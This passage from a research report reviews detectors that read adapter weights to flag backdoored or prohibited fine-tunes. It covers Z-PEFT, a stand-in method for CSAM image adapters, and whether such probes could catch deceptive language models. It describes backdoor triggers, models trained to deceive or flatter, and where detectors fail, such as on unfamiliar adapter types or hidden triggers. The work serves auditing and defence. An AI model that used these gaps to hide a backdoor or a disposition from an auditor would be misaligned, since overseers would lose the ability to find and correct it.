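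On the small model, poisoning shifted the statistic by about 4.2 times its standard deviation among clean adapters. On the larger model, the shift was only a quarter of the standard deviation, so an adapter's random seed affected its score much more than the backdoor did. More labelled adapters would give a better estimate of that small shift, but the scores of clean and poisoned adapters would overlap just as much. An auditor who calibrates such a statistic on small model organisms can't assume it will work on a larger model.

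### Unfamiliar attacks and adapter types

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested the detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues on attacks it hadn't seen. They used PADBench, a public library of 13,300 adapters, and four attacks on Llama-2 7B adapters that classify news stories. When they trained the detector on three attacks and tested it on the fourth, its AUC averaged 0.47.

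The detector did little better when it was trained and tested on the same attack. Its AUCs were between 0.41 and 0.64 for three of the four attacks, so poor transfer between attacks does not fully explain the failure. But Pitzalis and colleagues describe a version that uses five statistics from one layer, and PADBench supplies only query and value matrices, so the current version, which uses 20 numbers, might do better.

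Their own detector, Z-PEFT, computes 16 statistics of the singular values for each attention head in every layer. For Llama-2 7B, this comes to about 49,000 numbers per adapter. They fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, using about 850 labelled adapters in the experiment with the four news attacks. The table shows the results when they left something out of the training set.

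| Left out of training | AUC |
|---|---|
| One of the four news attacks | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| One adapter rank, from 8 to 2,048 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| DoRA or LoRA+, two variants of LoRA | 1.00 |
| A different backdoor attack, called Alpaca | 0.64 |
| AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank of each update during training | 0.26 |

Z-PEFT transferred well between the news attacks, so some backdoors leave similar traces. On AdaLoRA it did worse than chance, mostly ranking clean adapters as more suspicious than poisoned ones. It separated the two perfectly when AdaLoRA adapters were part of the training set. An auditor with a few labelled examples of the new type might therefore be able to correct the problem, though the experiment doesn't show how many are needed.

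### Training on a permitted stand-in

In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute studied how to identify image-generator adapters that produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Unlike backdoored adapters, which anyone can make for an experiment, researchers can't lawfully make these as positive examples. Even generating images to check a suspect adapter may be illegal.

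They therefore trained only harmless adapters and labelled them by a permitted stand-in attribute, the apparent age of the people in ordinary synthetic portraits. The main collection has 957 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Of these, 300 learned faces of adults, youths or children, and the rest learned animals, scenes, objects, textures or satellite images of land. Each adapter had a randomly chosen rank, learning rate and optimiser, so that these settings wouldn't reveal its subject.

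The detector uses the direction of each update and ignores its strength. In an idealised adapter, the update to one matrix is

$$\Delta W=\gamma\,w a^{\top},\qquad \Delta W x=\gamma\,(a^{\top}x)\,w .$$

Here $a$ is a cue in the input $x$, and $w$ is what the update adds to the output when the cue is present. The leading left singular vector $u_1$ points along $w$, whatever the strength $\gamma$. In the earlier toy update, which adds 6 to one weight, the left direction (1, 0) identifies the neuron that changes and the right direction (0, 1) identifies the input that changes it.

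The left direction should also depend less on the random seed. With the gradient $g=wa^{\top}$ and the random starting matrix $A$, the earlier one-step calculation gives the update

$$BA=-\eta\,w\,(A^{\top}A\,a)^{\top}.$$

The random matrix changes the cue but not $w$, so two adapters trained with different seeds can have nearly perpendicular updates and the same $u_1$. Consistent with this, Africa and colleagues identified an adapter's subject category with an average AUC of 0.979 from the left directions and 0.822 from the right ones.

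They took $u_1$ from 16 matrices, which gives 12,480 numbers per adapter, and trained simple classifiers on them. On the portraits, a classifier separated the three age groups with an average AUC of 0.993. All the faces came from one dataset, so differences between data sources can't explain this result. Predictions of the rank, learning rate and optimiser from $u_1$ were close to chance.

### Three adapters per category

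Africa and colleagues, who did no pretraining, also varied the number of labelled adapters. The average AUC across subject categories was about 0.87 with three adapters per category (fewer than 20 in total) and about 0.97 with 80 per category.

Plain least squares with 12,480 coefficients would need more than 62,000 labels. Three labels per category can be enough if the adapters in each category lie close together, because the classifier then needs only a rough estimate of each category's average, like the class means Arora and colleagues used.

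The task behind this curve is probably easier than it looks, because most categories came from different datasets. Singular values without their directions gave an AUC of 0.959. They can't show whether an adapter draws birds or landscapes, so the categories probably also differ in something simpler, such as how varied their images are. Birds were the only subject from two sources. A bird detector scored 0.957 when the sources were pooled, but 0.77 or 0.85 when it was tested on the source it wasn't trained on, depending on which source that was.

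Africa and colleagues tried an unsupervised method that flagged adapters unlike the rest of the collection. It worked well for textures and scenes (AUC 0.96 and 0.92), but when portraits were grouped by age, the attribute that matters, it did no better than chance (0.49). Some labels were therefore necessary, though these could come from harmless adapters.

### How far the stand-in carries

A screening tool should not give confident answers on adapters unrelated to its subject. Africa and colleagues applied the age classifier to 627 adapters for other subjects, and it gave none of them a probability above 0.7 for any age group. With 95% confidence, the rate of confident errors on such adapters is below about 0.5%. However, the classifier might also be unsure about a real target. The prohibited material combines the stand-in attribute with sexual content, which none of the training or test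 adapters contained. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee that the detector would work on such material.

The classifier was also tested on 270 adapters trained on mixtures of adult and child portraits. Although it had not been trained on mixtures, its estimate rose steadily with the share of child portraits (rank correlation 0.94). This weakly supports using a stand-in, since the detector responded to degrees of an attribute after learning it only as separate classes. However, the mixtures lay between two kinds of training example, whereas a real target lies outside them.

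The detector did worse when the attribute was hidden. Africa and colleagues trained 60 adapters that showed a given age group only after a trigger word, and 60 that showed it openly. The average AUC was 1.00 for the open adapters and 0.83 for the triggered ones, where the hardest age group scored 0.68. (The chance level for an AUC is 0.5, not 0.33 as the paper states.) They seem to have trained and tested on the open and triggered adapters separately. A detector trained only on open examples, which is what an auditor would usually have, could do worse on triggered ones.

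The triggered adapters were also perfectly distinguishable from the open ones. Training for the triggered adapters included extra harmless images to keep the attribute hidden, so the directions carry some information about how an adapter was trained, though not about its rank or learning rate.

Africa and colleagues also trained a separate detector on adapters for each of two other image generators, SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell. The detectors had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.978 for age. The method therefore works across base models, but each base model needs its own detector.

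### From image subjects to dispositions

An auditor looking for a deceptive model has a similar problem. The auditor is allowed to train one, but nobody knows how to make it deceive for the same reasons as a model that became deceptive by accident. Six of the 13 model organisms that Kane and colleagues screened failed, which suggests that training often fails to instil even much simpler behaviours. The auditor could instead train the detector on models with behaviours that are easy to implant and measure, such as withholding a harmless fact when a prompt suggests that nobody will check, and hope that the detector also responds to serious deception.

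Generalizing from withholding a harmless fact to deceiving a developer about something important requires a larger assumption than the image detector does. Apparent age is by definition part of what Africa and colleagues want to detect. But these two behaviours are not linked by definition, and they could change quite different weights.

A disposition also depends on when a model does something. A model that agrees with users who are right may give the same kinds of answer as one that agrees with users who are wrong. They differ in the condition under which they agree. In the idealised update, this condition is represented by the cue $a$, which $u_1$ leaves out. An auditor could add the right singular vectors, but these depend most on the random seed.

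A detector based on $u_1$ also can't distinguish an update from its negative, because the two have the same left singular vectors apart from an arbitrary sign. This is a serious problem when an organism learned to deceive and its control learned to be honest on the same prompts, though it hardly matters for an adapter that draws birds, since few people train adapters to remove birds. The inner products in TRACE keep the sign, so they would distinguish the organism from its control.

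The leading direction may not contain the disposition at all. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examines models that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task. The researchers subtracted the part of the weight change along directions associated with a misaligned persona. This did not reduce broad misalignment clearly more than it damaged performance on the narrow task in any of the three models tested. They conclude that the disposition depends on weight directions that none of their methods isolates. This is weaker evidence against detection than against removal, because a detector only needs to find something that reliably accompanies the disposition. The result still makes it unlikely that one direction per matrix will work as well here as it did for image subjects.

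The image detector is also easier to test. Africa and colleagues hope law-enforcement partners, who may have access to real examples, will evaluate their method in more realistic settings. No institution has a collection of models known to have become deceptive without anyone intending it.

### The closest direct test

A full test of the proposal would pretrain a weight encoder without labels, fit a probe on a few tens of model organisms and test it on dispositions absent from training. Searches of recent preprints found no such experiment, though one may exist elsewhere. In the closest studies, Asefaw and colleagues had no disposition labels, and Han and colleagues had neither disposition labels nor a small training set.

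Paul's experiment used no pretraining, but it comes closest to this report's setting in number of labels, with 23 adapters for training and 11 for testing. The classifier scored perfectly on the 11 test adapters, but it could have done so by recognising DPO. Most of the harmful adapters were trained with DPO on reversed preferences, while the healthy ones came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on good answers.

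In a second comparison that avoids this, Paul used DPO with identical settings to train eight adapters to prefer harmful answers and six to prefer unhelpful ones. The classifier told these apart perfectly too, which is better evidence that weights record what a model learned. Paul's main classifier relied most on statistics that compared the directions of each update with those of an average healthy adapter. Their coefficients were about ten times as large as those for the update's shape and 30 times as large as those for its size.

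But that test set had only five adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, a random ranking would separate them perfectly one time in ten. The 14 adapters were also far from independent. All had the same random seed and 200 training examples, and they differed mainly in the number of training steps, from 50 to 2,000. Those with the same objective may be little more than successive checkpoints of one run, so the classifier may have learned from roughly one independent example of each kind.

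Some of the labels are also doubtful. The adapters trained to give unhelpful answers complied with 15.3% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for the healthy ones, and the benchmark did not measure unhelpfulness. Their label therefore reflects what they were trained to do, which nobody confirmed in their behaviour. Flattery was the only disposition that Paul kept entirely out of the detector's training, and the four adapters trained to flatter could not produce coherent text.
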